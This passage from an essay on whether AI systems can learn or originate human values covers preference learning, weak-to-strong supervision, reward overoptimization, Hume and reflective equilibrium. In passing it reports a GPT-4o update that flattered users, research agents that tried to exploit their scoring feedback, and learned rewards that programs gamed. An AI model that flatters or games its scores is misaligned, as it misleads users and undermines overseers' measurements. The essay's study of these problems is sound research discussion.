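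OpenAI didn't publish a test with the thumbs data left out, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery that data caused. By OpenAI's account, the new model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

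One could object that the users really did prefer the flattering answers, and that a company that overrules them is substituting its own taste for theirs. OpenAI did substitute its own taste. Its tests before a release include what its staff call "vibe checks", in which experienced people talk to the model and use what the company calls "judgment and taste". After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give these checks more weight and to block a release because of them even when users' responses looked good. It also appealed to its Model Spec, a published statement of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

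The users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were evidence of something, probably of how an answer felt when they read it. Users might not still approve after a month of being told that their impulses were sound, and many will never have thought about whether they would. OpenAI had to answer that question for them, first when it decided how much a thumbs-up should count in training and again when it withdrew the model.

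### Reasons and roles

If preferences are this unstable, one could try to teach a machine what people base them on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference contains little information, only that one thing is better than another. People form preferences by applying richer concepts, such as beauty, honesty or helpfulness, which they use to describe things as well as judge them.

They propose modelling a decision in three stages. The editor first evaluates a photograph of a flood on several scales, such as whether it is striking, accurate and fair to the people in it. Next she weighs these against each other as far as she can, which may leave some pictures unranked. Finally she decides, because page 14 needs a picture. A program that learned only from the last stage would learn that she rejected the flood photograph. If it also had her reasons, it could predict that she would have printed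 the photograph if the family in the foreground had given permission.

This model allows gaps in the ranking and explains how a preference can be new without being arbitrary. But it requires the program to learn what "fair to the people in it" means, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that choices alone contain enough information for this. They suggest starting from language models, which have learned a good deal about such words from human writing.

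Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest a way to handle mistakes. Many biases look like sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and memory, so a program could assume that people make good use of limited resources. It would then give more weight to decisions that people had thought about for longer than to impulsive ones. Unlike a preference for short programs, this assumption might rule out the man who always picks what he wants least. They acknowledge that part of its appeal is normative, because it is an attempt to make sense of people as rational.

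Their larger proposal is to stop using anyone's preferences as the target. They think an AI system should meet standards that suit its role, as we expect of an accountant or a nurse, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A good assistant, for example, doesn't flatter, even if the person it works for enjoys it. This fits the GPT-4o case well, since OpenAI's complaint was that the update broke a published rule. But Li points out that the quality of negotiated standards depends on whether a community has the means to discuss and agree on them.

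Standards like these require people to agree on them, since that agreement is the reason to follow them, but they don't require any individual to have a complete value function. A system built this way would rely less on data about people's preferences and more on their endorsement, so it would depend on people for its justification even more clearly than a program that copies the editor.

### Learning what you value

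People say things like "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I hated it." In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, John Wentworth and David Lorell take such remarks literally. They think a person's values are a structure in the mind that the person doesn't fully know but forms beliefs about, using reward as evidence. By reward they mean the brain's signals of pleasure and disgust.

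Their example is a man who eats escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. Then he learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted, so he lowers his estimate. On reflection he decides that the disgust doesn't tell him much. Suppose he would feel disgust at 90% of the foods he doesn't really value and 10% of those he does. If he started out 50% sure that he values escamoles, the disgust should make him 90% sure that he doesn't. But if he knows that he would feel disgust at eating any insect, whatever his values, the disgust is equally likely whether or not he values escamoles, and he should stay at 50%.

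On this view premise 3 is true, but labels and choices record people's guesses about their values, and the guesses may be wrong. This view would explain why someone can regret a choice made with full information. Its weak point is the evidence that people have fixed values to discover. Someone would also say "I thought I wanted X" if their values had changed, or if they had made up their mind for the first time. If people were discovering fixed values, we would expect different starting guesses to converge with experience. They didn't converge in Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's experiments with noises, though an hour in a laboratory is little time to find out what one values.

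Giles and Chan (2020) show in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* that people who really are finding out what they like can reveal more through their choices than experts do. Suppose there are two buttons, and each delivers an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she likes. Someone who doesn't know it might press the left button and get an apple. If she then presses left again, that suggests she likes apples, and if she switches, that suggests she doesn't.

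However, the program has to assume that she is learning. In a simulated maze with 25 possible reward functions, a program that wrongly assumed the learner already knew what she was doing gave the right one a probability only slightly above chance (4%), even after watching 181 attempts. Programs that correctly assumed that she was learning but were wrong about how usually did much better. All the simulated learners had a fixed reward function to learn about, so these results don't show what a program would infer from someone whose values were still forming.

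### Who finishes the function

Until the twentieth century, American law held that a landowner also owned the air above the land, to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed, because otherwise every flight across the country would have exposed the airline to countless lawsuits (Sotala, 2016, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*). A program that had learned people's preferences about land in 1900 would have learned the old rule, and it could not have predicted the change without knowing why people wanted to own land.

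Farmers in 1900 had reasons for caring about their land, such as growing food and keeping strangers out, and these made some answers about flight paths better than others. But they probably didn't already have a view on the question. Premise 3 is therefore false if it requires people to have a finished value function. A weaker version is safe, namely that before anyone trains a machine, people already have reasons, feelings and some firm rankings, and use these to work out the rest when they have to.

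Where people have no settled values to copy, the machine still depends on human judgment, because someone, often a designer, fills the gaps. Sotala wants machines to learn values from what people like rather than what they merely crave, because brain research shows that a person can have one without the other. His reason for choosing liking is an intuition, which he calls a preliminary conjecture. Kleinberg and colleagues' choice of the considered self and OpenAI's choice of how much a thumbs-up should count likewise didn't come from users' data.

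The gaps do complicate the sceptic's claim that neither method originates values. When the editor began scoring her 2,000 photographs, she may have had no opinion about fog. By the thousandth she had one, formed partly in response to the order of the pictures and to a scale that made her put a number on each. So some of the taste the publisher paid to record didn't exist until she started scoring. The program still learned the opinion from a person, since she formed it herself, but she might have ended up liking fog if the programmer had shuffled the pictures differently.

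## Whether a learner can judge better than the people it learned from

If the order of the pictures helped shape the editor's opinion of fog, her publisher might hope that the program will judge better than she does. Premise 4 of the sceptic's argument, that neither method contains a standard for correcting the values it learns, gives a reason to doubt this. But "better" can mean two things. On Friday afternoons the editor is tired and gives some good pictures low scores that she would regret on Monday. A program that avoided those mistakes would do better than she does by her own standard. She also scores sunsets two points too high, but she would defend those scores on any day, so a program would need a better standard than hers to correct them.

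Programs can already do the first of these, and premise 4 doesn't deny it.

### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose several judges each pick the better of two photographs 70% of the time, and one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

With 25 judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A program that learns the majority's answers will therefore be right more often than any judge it learned from.

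Now suppose the judges all overrate sunsets. A fifth of the pairs include a sunset, and on those pairs each judge is right only 30% of the time. On the rest, each is right 80% of the time, so each judge's overall accuracy is still 70%.

| Judges | Majority right, separate mistakes | Majority right, shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |
| Any larger number | Approaches 100% | Stays at 80% |

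With 25 judges, nearly all the majority's remaining mistakes are about sunsets, and it makes them more reliably than any one judge would.

Comparing the judges with each other won't uncover the problem. Write each judge's score as the picture's merit $f$, plus an error $c$ that they all share, plus an error of the judge's own. Subtract one judge's score from another's and both $f$ and $c$ disappear:

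$$(f + c + e_1) - (f + c + e_2) = e_1 - e_2$$

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a more general result about programs that learn from several imperfect supervisors. It constructs two situations in which the supervisors give exactly the same answers, but a program trained on the first supervisor's answers ends up better than that supervisor in one and worse in the other. A few trustworthy labels can show which situation the program is in, but no amount of unlabelled data can. For taste, those labels would have to come from somebody who doesn't share the weakness for sunsets.

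### Weak players and a stronger program

A program can pool people's judgments without anyone holding a vote. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small models to predict the next move in games from an online chess site, using only games by players up to a certain rating. A model trained only on games by players rated 1000 or below played at around 1500.

The improvement came from how the model chose its moves. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the rest divide evenly between two blunders. A model that copies these frequencies blunders 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that perfectly copies a group's mix of moves can't do better on average than the group's best player. But programmers can make likely moves more likely by lowering a setting called the "temperature". At temperature $\tau$, a move with probability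 $p$ gets a weight of $p^{1/\tau}$. At a temperature of 0.1, the best move's share rises from 40% to 90%, and close to zero the model always plays the most popular move.

If the most popular move in a position is a blunder, a low temperature makes the model blunder every time. The method also needs players who make different mistakes. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, probably because stronger players vary less in their moves. Zhang and colleagues say that their method removes errors, and that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

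### Going beyond the best demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning has more trouble surpassing people, because it usually looks for rewards that would make their behaviour nearly optimal. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, addressed this by also using a ranking of the demonstrations. Suppose a driver completes three laps in 90, 80 and 70 seconds, and her instructor ranks the faster laps higher. If she braked later each time, a program can infer that later braking is better. It might then complete a lap in 60 seconds, or it might brake too late and leave the track.

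One program received 12 recorded games, ranked from worst to best, with the score hidden. It used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward for each moment of play that would give the better games higher totals. A second program then learned to play for that reward, and it outscored the best recorded game in seven of eight Atari titles.

| Game | Best recorded game | Program's average |
|---|---|---|
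| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

The learned reward wasn't always good. In Pong, it rewarded long games more than winning ones. In Q*bert, it matched the real score poorly. The program scored highly there because it found a way to make an enemy jump off the edge of the board, a trick that wasn't in the recordings.

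The rankings in these tests came from the games' real scores. When paid volunteers compared pairs of recordings instead, they ranked 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and the program still beat the best recording in five of eight games. The program can outperform its examples, but the ranking determines what counts as better. Brown and colleagues also tested simulated robots without explicit rankings, by assuming that a learner's later attempts are better than its earlier ones. That worked fairly well, but it replaces the labels with a normative assumption, and it would fail with someone picking up bad habits.

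### Weak supervisors and strong students

AI developers have a practical reason to care about this, since people may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI set up an imitation of the problem, which *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarizes. They fine-tuned a model at the level of GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, and the student outperformed its supervisor. The usual measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

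$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the score the same student reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 75% right has recovered three quarters of the gap between them.

A common explanation is that the strong model can already do the task and the weak supervisor's labels only bring out that ability, as the subtitle of *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), "Feature Elicitation from Latent Knowledge", suggests. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that the strong model needs pre-training to surpass its supervisor, and prove that its progress stops at a limit set by the supervisor's bias.

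The errors the student picks up depend on what it can represent. Li and Cai give an example with two groups of supervisors, each with an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 with the first group and 6 with the second, because it can reproduce the second group's largest errors but not the first's. In the editor's case, the program can easily learn to add two points for a sunset, which is a problem for the publisher, but it can't easily learn the errors the editor made when tired on a Friday, because nothing in the pictures shows that the editor was tired.

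In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chatbot preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. The agents' best idea also worked on mathematics and programming problems. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' leading ideas on a much larger model with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

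One of the agents' methods recovered 93%. It gets nearly all its skill from the strong model, by searching inside it, without labels, for a direction that separates one kind of answer from the other. The search can't determine which end of the direction is "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak supervisor's labels.

The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked and see their scores, which were calculated from correct labels on a computer outside their workspace. These scores were a second source of supervision, and the agents tried to exploit them. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead trains a network to predict which of a weak supervisor's labels are correct. The student learns only from the labels the network predicts are correct, and can then supervise a stronger student. To train such a network on judgments of taste, somebody would first have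 to say which of the editor's scores were correct.

### Outcomes nobody has judged

A learner could also improve on its teachers by judging things that they have never considered. De Font-Reaulx calls the difficulty of doing this the value generalization problem. People can show a machine how they feel about only some outcomes, and a machine that matches them perfectly on those could judge the others in any way. Statistics from many people can help predict whether someone will like a band they haven't heard, but not how they would judge a catastrophe that has no precedent. The problem also grows with the machine's abilities, because a program that could change the climate needs far more information about what people value than one that picks the next song.

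His solution is to work out new values from old ones. Suppose somebody offers the magazine a beautiful AI-generated picture, and the editor has never had to decide about one. She would rate the picture itself at 9. She also cares about her readers' trust, and losing it would be worth −50 to her. If she thinks that the chance of losing it is 40% with the picture and 10% without, the picture's effect on trust is worth

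$$0.4 \times (-50) - 0.1 \times (-50) = -15$$

Its total value to her is $9 - 15 = -6$, so the program can predict that she will turn it down. This prediction extends her judgments, but every number in the sum comes from her. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do if the numbers are based on a false belief, as when someone smokes because they think it is harmless.

Another approach is to rely on resemblance. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, imagine a household robot that steals a sweet and gets a telling-off. It should conclude that it mustn't do other harmful things either, which requires it to see which actions are alike. In a simple version of their model, the robot knows two actions' moral scores, $y_0$ and $y_1$, and predicts the score of a new one as

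$$\hat{y} = \frac{c\,(y_0 + y_1)}{1 + k}$$

where $c$ is how similar the new action is to the known ones, and $k$ is how similar those two are to each other. Suppose the known scores are −2 and −1 and $k$ is 0.2. A robot that puts the similarity at 0.6 predicts −1.5 for the new action, while one that puts it at 0.1 predicts −0.25 and may well go ahead. In experiments covering ten kinds of values, such as honesty and fairness, models whose similarity ratings were closer to people's learned faster, took fewer harmful actions and did better on actions they hadn't met. Here, too, people provide the standard, since the best similarity ratings are the ones that match theirs.

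The best evidence about unpublished human judgments comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 28 short life stories, varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work, and asked 2,907 Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. They put the same pairs to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, before any of the human results were public.

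Two people who saw the same pair of lives agreed on which to choose 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about 66% of the time, or 68% when it reasoned before answering. So GPT-5.4's choice is a better guide to a stranger's choice than another person's choice is.

The researchers warn against concluding that language models know our preferences better than we do. When people saw the same pair of lives again four weeks later, they repeated their choice only 74% of the time. The researchers estimate that people answer at random about 30% of the time, and that on a typical pair 20% of them really do prefer the less popular life. Even someone who always chose the life that the majority really prefers would therefore agree with a randomly chosen respondent only 71% of the time. GPT-5.4 came close to this rate because it followed the majority on an estimated 86% to 92%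 of pairs, though these estimates have a standard error of about 12 points.

This is pooling again, with its usual disadvantage for people in the minority. Telling the model about a respondent's age, family and attitudes didn't noticeably improve its predictions. When the model answered without reasoning, the order of the stories affected its answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. The particular lives were new, but they contained familiar things like marriages, jobs and illnesses, so we can't tell from the study how well a model would predict people's views of something without precedent.

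### Pushing a learned score too far

Predicting people's judgments of new cases is easier than searching for the case with the highest predicted score. If the publisher has the program pick the best of ten photographs, she will probably get a good one, but if it picks from ten million generated pictures, it will likely choose one that it badly overrates.

Random error explains some of this. Suppose a picture's score is its merit plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Then, on average, half of a winner's lead over the typical picture is merit and half is error. Such errors mean the search improves the pictures less than the scores suggest, but a higher-scoring picture is still better on average. The results get worse only if the program is wrong in a more systematic way about pictures unlike those it learned from.

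They do get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured by how much. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. The researchers then had a chatbot write $n$ answers to each question and kept the one that a smaller model scored highest. As $n$ grew, the gold score of the chosen answers first rose and then fell, following the curve

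$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selection has moved from the chatbot's normal answers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The plot below shows its shape with made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$.

| Answers to choose from | Gold score of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
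| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 1 million | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | About 0 |

Training the chatbot on the learned score, instead of selecting among its answers, produced a similar rise and fall that followed a slightly different formula. Larger reward models and more comparisons helped. A penalty for moving away from the original chatbot worked like stopping the training early and made no measurable difference to the best trade-off.

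*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for methods that train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgments in place of people's. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimization has persisted across training methods and in systems that choose among finished answers.

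More comparisons help surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a set of comparisons can support, whatever method a developer uses to learn from them. In a simplified model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$, which equals $d^2$ in the notation above, is how far the developer lets the system move from its starting point. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 1.4. A developer who raises $K$ much beyond $\ln M$ gains nothing and risks over-optimizing.

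The formula fitted the experimental results over that range well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model. The experiments again used a large reward model in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an extreme case of this worry, in which an agent pursues a fixed, slightly wrong objective and chooses actions only for their outcomes. An incompetent agent is harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. Under the conditions of their theorem, an extremely capable agent almost always causes a disaster, and preventing this by improving the objective would require an impractical amount of information from people. An agent with limited capabilities can do better than both the incompetent agent and the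 extremely capable one.

One of those conditions is that almost all the outcomes a capable agent could bring about are far worse than the present, which is plausible for a power grid and less so for a magazine. The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the objective. People often do, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, but they have to notice the problem while they can still act. The measured curves show the same problem on a small scale. The learned score keeps rising after the quality of the answers has peaked, and the decline shows only when people, or whatever stands in for them, judge the answers again.

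### Hume's true judges

Asking the editor to score again won't correct her scores for sunsets, because they reflect what she really thinks. Calling those scores mistaken requires a standard that she could fail to meet. David Hume, to whom Tong and colleagues appeal in their work on citations, proposed one in his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). Hume granted that a feeling of pleasure can't be false, since it makes no claim about anything beyond itself, but he thought that some people are better placed than others to respond to a work. He took the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of true judges, who have good sense and delicate perception, are well practised, have compared many works, and are free from prejudice.

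Hume illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. The key proves that both men could taste what was there, but not that a hint of leather makes wine worse. A drinker who liked the leather could have had an equally good palate.

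The usual objection is that the standard is circular. Good works are the ones that true judges approve, but we seem to need to know which works are good in order to recognize a true judge. Otherwise, someone who had spent thirty years carefully comparing mediocre paintings would qualify.

In 1967 the philosopher Peter Kivy replied that we can recognize some of the qualities, such as good sense or a lack of prejudice, from how someone behaves outside art. Another reply starts with works that have outlasted many changes of fashion. Hume observed that Homer had pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. We can use such works to find the people who appreciate them best, and then ask those people about new works. Jerrold Levinson, who defended a version of this reply in 2002, added that the rest of us have reason to listen to them, because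 if people who know both lasting works and others find the lasting ones more rewarding, we probably would too.

I think these replies remove the circularity, but they still depend on human judgment. On Kivy's account, somebody has to decide that good sense and freedom from prejudice make a person's verdicts better. Levinson's test relies on what many generations of readers enjoyed, which is a very large and unusually good set of labels, but later readers can still correct it. Hume thought that ranking John Bunyan as the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife, because he considered Addison far better. Most critics today would put Bunyan well ahead.

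A program could apply some of Hume's tests. Suppose it asks the editor to score 200 pictures again with the photographers' names hidden, and the unknown photographers' scores go up by a point. The program has found something she didn't know about herself, and she may be grateful. But her scores would also have changed if it had hidden the colours instead, and nobody would call that prejudice. Only the effect of the names counts as prejudice, because people have decided that a photographer's fame shouldn't affect the score. The test measures how large that effect is, but the reason to correct it comes from people's decision.

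Hume also admitted that true judges would still disagree about some things. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thought it pointless to look for a standard that would settle which preference is right.

### Reflective equilibrium

If nobody can agree on the true judges, the editor could try to correct herself. Nelson Goodman described a way of doing this for rules of logic in 1955, and John Rawls applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), calling it reflective equilibrium. A person compares her judgments about particular cases with her general principles. Where they conflict, she keeps revising whichever she is less sure of until they fit together.

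Suppose the editor's rule is never to print a picture if the person in it would object, but she is proud of having printed one of a factory owner dumping waste in a river. She could give up the rule or regret the picture, but she decides to make an exception for serious wrongdoing. Under the new rule, she should have printed a picture of a violent policeman that she turned down last year, so she reconsiders that decision too. She may end up with views she didn't hold at the start and that nobody taught her.

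A program could be very useful for searching her 2,000 scores and every back issue for conflicts that she would never notice. But it can't tell from a conflict which judgment is wrong. A programmer might tell it to change as few judgments as possible, but then it would keep any prejudice she had applied often enough, such as the one about sunsets, and change a single fair-minded exception to match.

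Consistency also has the weakness that the prankster exploited when he reversed the editor's scores. If we reverse all her judgments and principles together, they fit one another just as well as before. Her reflection starts in one direction rather than the other only because she already trusts some of her judgments.

Critics have therefore complained that starting from bad judgments leads to bad judgments. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued in 1980 that a gambler who thinks tails is "due" after a run of heads might find, on reflection, that his bets and his rule agree perfectly. In 2010 Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagined someone whose considered judgment is that people ought occasionally to kill at random, and who could reach reflective equilibrium without giving up that judgment.

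Rawls's defenders have two good replies. Norman Daniels argued in 1979 that the equilibrium should be wide, meaning that it should also include rival moral theories and what we know from psychology and other sciences. This answers the case of the gambler, because the evidence about coins contradicts his rule. It is a weaker answer to the case of the random killer, who needn't be wrong about any fact. T. M. Scanlon replies that there is no real alternative, since any other method of testing moral judgments has to rely on some that we already accept. I think this is right as a defence of reflective equilibrium, but it is also very close to the sceptic's own claim.

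### Extrapolated volition

Reflection takes time, and most people never finish it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a powerful machine should predict where people's reflection would lead and act on the prediction. In his simplest example, a man who wants a diamond asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful machine with this information would give him box B. Yudkowsky extends the idea to what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his proposal, the machine should act only where these extrapolated wishes broadly agree.

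In the diamond case, the machine supplies a fact that serves the man's own goal. The phrase about the people we wished we were also allows a machine to correct people's goals, by using other goals they already have. If the editor wishes she were less impressed by famous names, a machine can predict what she would choose if that wish came true. If she doesn't wish to be less fond of sunsets, and wouldn't come to wish it by learning more or thinking longer, the extrapolated editor is fond of them too.

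The programmers would also have to decide how the extrapolation runs. The editor's view of fog depended on the order in which she saw the pictures, and her considered view of privacy might depend on whether she thought first about the factory owner or about a grieving family. The programmers would have to choose an order or average over many, and decide how long the imagined reflection lasts. Yudkowsky answers that people's wishes should govern these choices too. This is a reasonable aim, but the machine can't determine how we would want the extrapolation done until it has some way of extrapolating that wish, and the programmers have to provide the first one.

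Short extrapolations can be tested. The program could predict what the editor will think of 200 pictures after she has spent a year scoring with the names hidden, and the publisher could ask her when the year is over. Nobody could check a prediction of what all of humanity would think after a thousand years of reflection. A machine that acted on that prediction would be pushing a learned score much further from its evidence than any of the chatbot experiments did.

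Even the one-year test needs interpretation. Suppose the program predicts that the editor will come to like fog, and after a year she still doesn't. If her answer counts, the program was wrong, and her new judgment has corrected it. The programmer might object that she hasn't reflected properly yet, but he would then have to say what proper reflection is, which the program didn't learn from her scores.

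## Whether values could come from something other than human judgments

Since the programmer can't learn from the editor's scores what proper reflection is, he might look for a standard that doesn't come from anyone's judgments. The sceptic's argument doesn't rule this out, because it covers only two methods. Some people go further and conclude that a machine's values can come only from people. The best-known reason for thinking so is the gap David Hume pointed out between facts and values.

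### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that writers on morality describe how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how things ought to be. Facts alone don't logically imply an "ought". For example, if nine out of ten editors retouch their news photographs, it doesn't follow that the tenth should.

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue that anyone who teaches machines ethics purely from human behaviour jumps this gap. They call the mistake the naturalistic fallacy. According to *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher G. E. Moore coined the phrase in 1903. One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. Professional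 ethicists might not be better teachers. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which irrelevant factors swayed ethicists' judgments as easily as other people's.

One proposal uses ethical principles to determine what would make an action right, and machine learning to find out whether the world meets those conditions. One such principle starts from the idea that if certain reasons justify an action for me, they justify it for anyone in my position. I must therefore be able to rationally believe that my reasons would still hold if everyone who had them did the same thing.

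Suppose I steal a watch because I want one and can get away with it. If everyone in that position stole, shops would lock up their watches and I couldn't get away with it, so the theft fails the test. A machine could check this prediction by collecting shop owners' answers about what they would do. Similarly, if other drivers would ignore sirens once every ambulance used them on every trip, an ambulance driver may not do this just to arrive sooner. Suppose the editor retouches news photographs because the retouched ones look more striking and readers will think they are genuine. If readers would stop trusting photographs once every editor did this, retouching is wrong, even if she has done it often.

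The facts here include people's beliefs and expectations, but Kim and colleagues say the principle itself comes from the logic of acting for reasons, not from a survey. They don't defend the tradition behind this view in the paper. One difficulty is how to describe the agent's reasons. A thief could say that he steals watches only on his fortieth birthday, and shops could easily survive so few thefts. Kim and colleagues require the most general reasons that the agent really takes to justify the action. This rules out the birthday, but the machine then has to work out the thief's real reasons.

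Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, make a related criticism of inverse reinforcement learning. They imagine an agent in a shop with a trinket that is worth 60 to the agent and costs 30. If the agent shoplifts, there is a chance $p$ of getting caught and losing 100. Leaving aside a tiny penalty for time spent in the shop, buying the trinket is worth $60 - 30 = 30$ and stealing it is worth

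$$60 - 100p$$

so stealing is better whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30%. A program that learns from watching this agent will learn to shoplift, and it will have understood the agent perfectly.

Arnold and colleagues want machines to represent legal and moral norms explicitly, so that people can inspect and correct them. They also point out that one norm can produce very different behaviour. When somebody is in pain, one person calls a nurse and another rushes over to hold the patient's hand. A program that only observed them would record two contradictory actions. Kim and colleagues largely agree, but they ask what the program would still learn by observation once people had written the norms down. If it still learned some norms that way, the gap between observed behaviour and norms would return.

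The obvious reply is that a system can learn people's values faithfully without justifying them. Arnold and colleagues quote a proposal by Stuart Russell and two colleagues in which a system "infers the preferences of another rational or nearly rational actor". Such a system draws a conclusion about what someone prefers, and inferring a fact from other facts is no fallacy, just as accurately translating someone else's lie isn't lying. This is a good defence of the learning method, but it doesn't cover the publisher who lets the program choose the pictures, because she needs a reason to think that the editor's taste is worth following. Gabriel suggests that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, without first settling which principles are true. That reason for accepting a principle would depend on people's endorsement.

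Hume's gap, however, gives no reason to think that people are the only possible source of values. It separates "ought" from every kind of fact, including the fact that people approve of something. If a machine's built-in drives can't justify a value, human approval can't do so by itself either. We therefore have to examine the other candidates.

### Proofs and games

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used one to train AlphaProof, the first program to win a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more. People supplied some of the data, but the validity of a new proof didn't depend on their opinion of it.

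AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, depended on people even less. It found new strategies that changed how people play. To do this, it had to learn a value function in the narrow sense, an estimate of how likely each position is to lead to a win. Telling good positions from bad ones is a kind of taste, since the rules of chess don't specify which of two unfinished games is going better. AlphaZero developed this taste without people supplying it.

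A machine can therefore originate evaluations. But AlphaZero assigns a high value to a strong position only because it leads to winning, which people defined when they wrote the rules. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, an outcome's value is its worth in itself plus its impact on other outcomes. AlphaZero worked out the impacts from the worth that people had supplied. If they had made the goal to lose as quickly as possible, it would have learned to evaluate positions by that goal just as well.

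AlphaProof has the same limit. Its checker accepts any correctly proved theorem, whether dull or profound, so it can't determine which questions are worth asking. Braverman leaves that choice to mathematicians.

### Measuring research taste by results

Research taste is harder to check than a proof. The TASTE benchmark of safety proposals tests it by measuring whether a model agrees with experts. TasteVal, by Jaffe and Sherburn, instead compares how much computing a model and the best human expert need to reach the same score. A model could therefore outperform the best expert on TasteVal even if every expert thought its proposed experiments were foolish.

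Experts' opinions of an experiment don't affect the score, but people set up the contest. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the eight tasks, whose subjects include modelling human preferences. They chose what to score and what counted as cheating, such as training on the validation data. Two models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, refused one of the tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated this as missing data rather than failure. That seems fair, but a measure of computing efficiency can't determine whether the models were right to refuse.

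To test how much the models relied on the score, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation data and the scoring rule for four of the tasks, telling the model only that a score existed. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the best expert's efficiency to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, either drop could be due to chance. The models built their own tests in almost every run, and Opus 5.0 often used public datasets as stand-ins for the hidden one. Building a test is closer to choosing a goal than passing a test is, but these tests were still meant to match a target that someone else had chosen.

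### Rewards from experience

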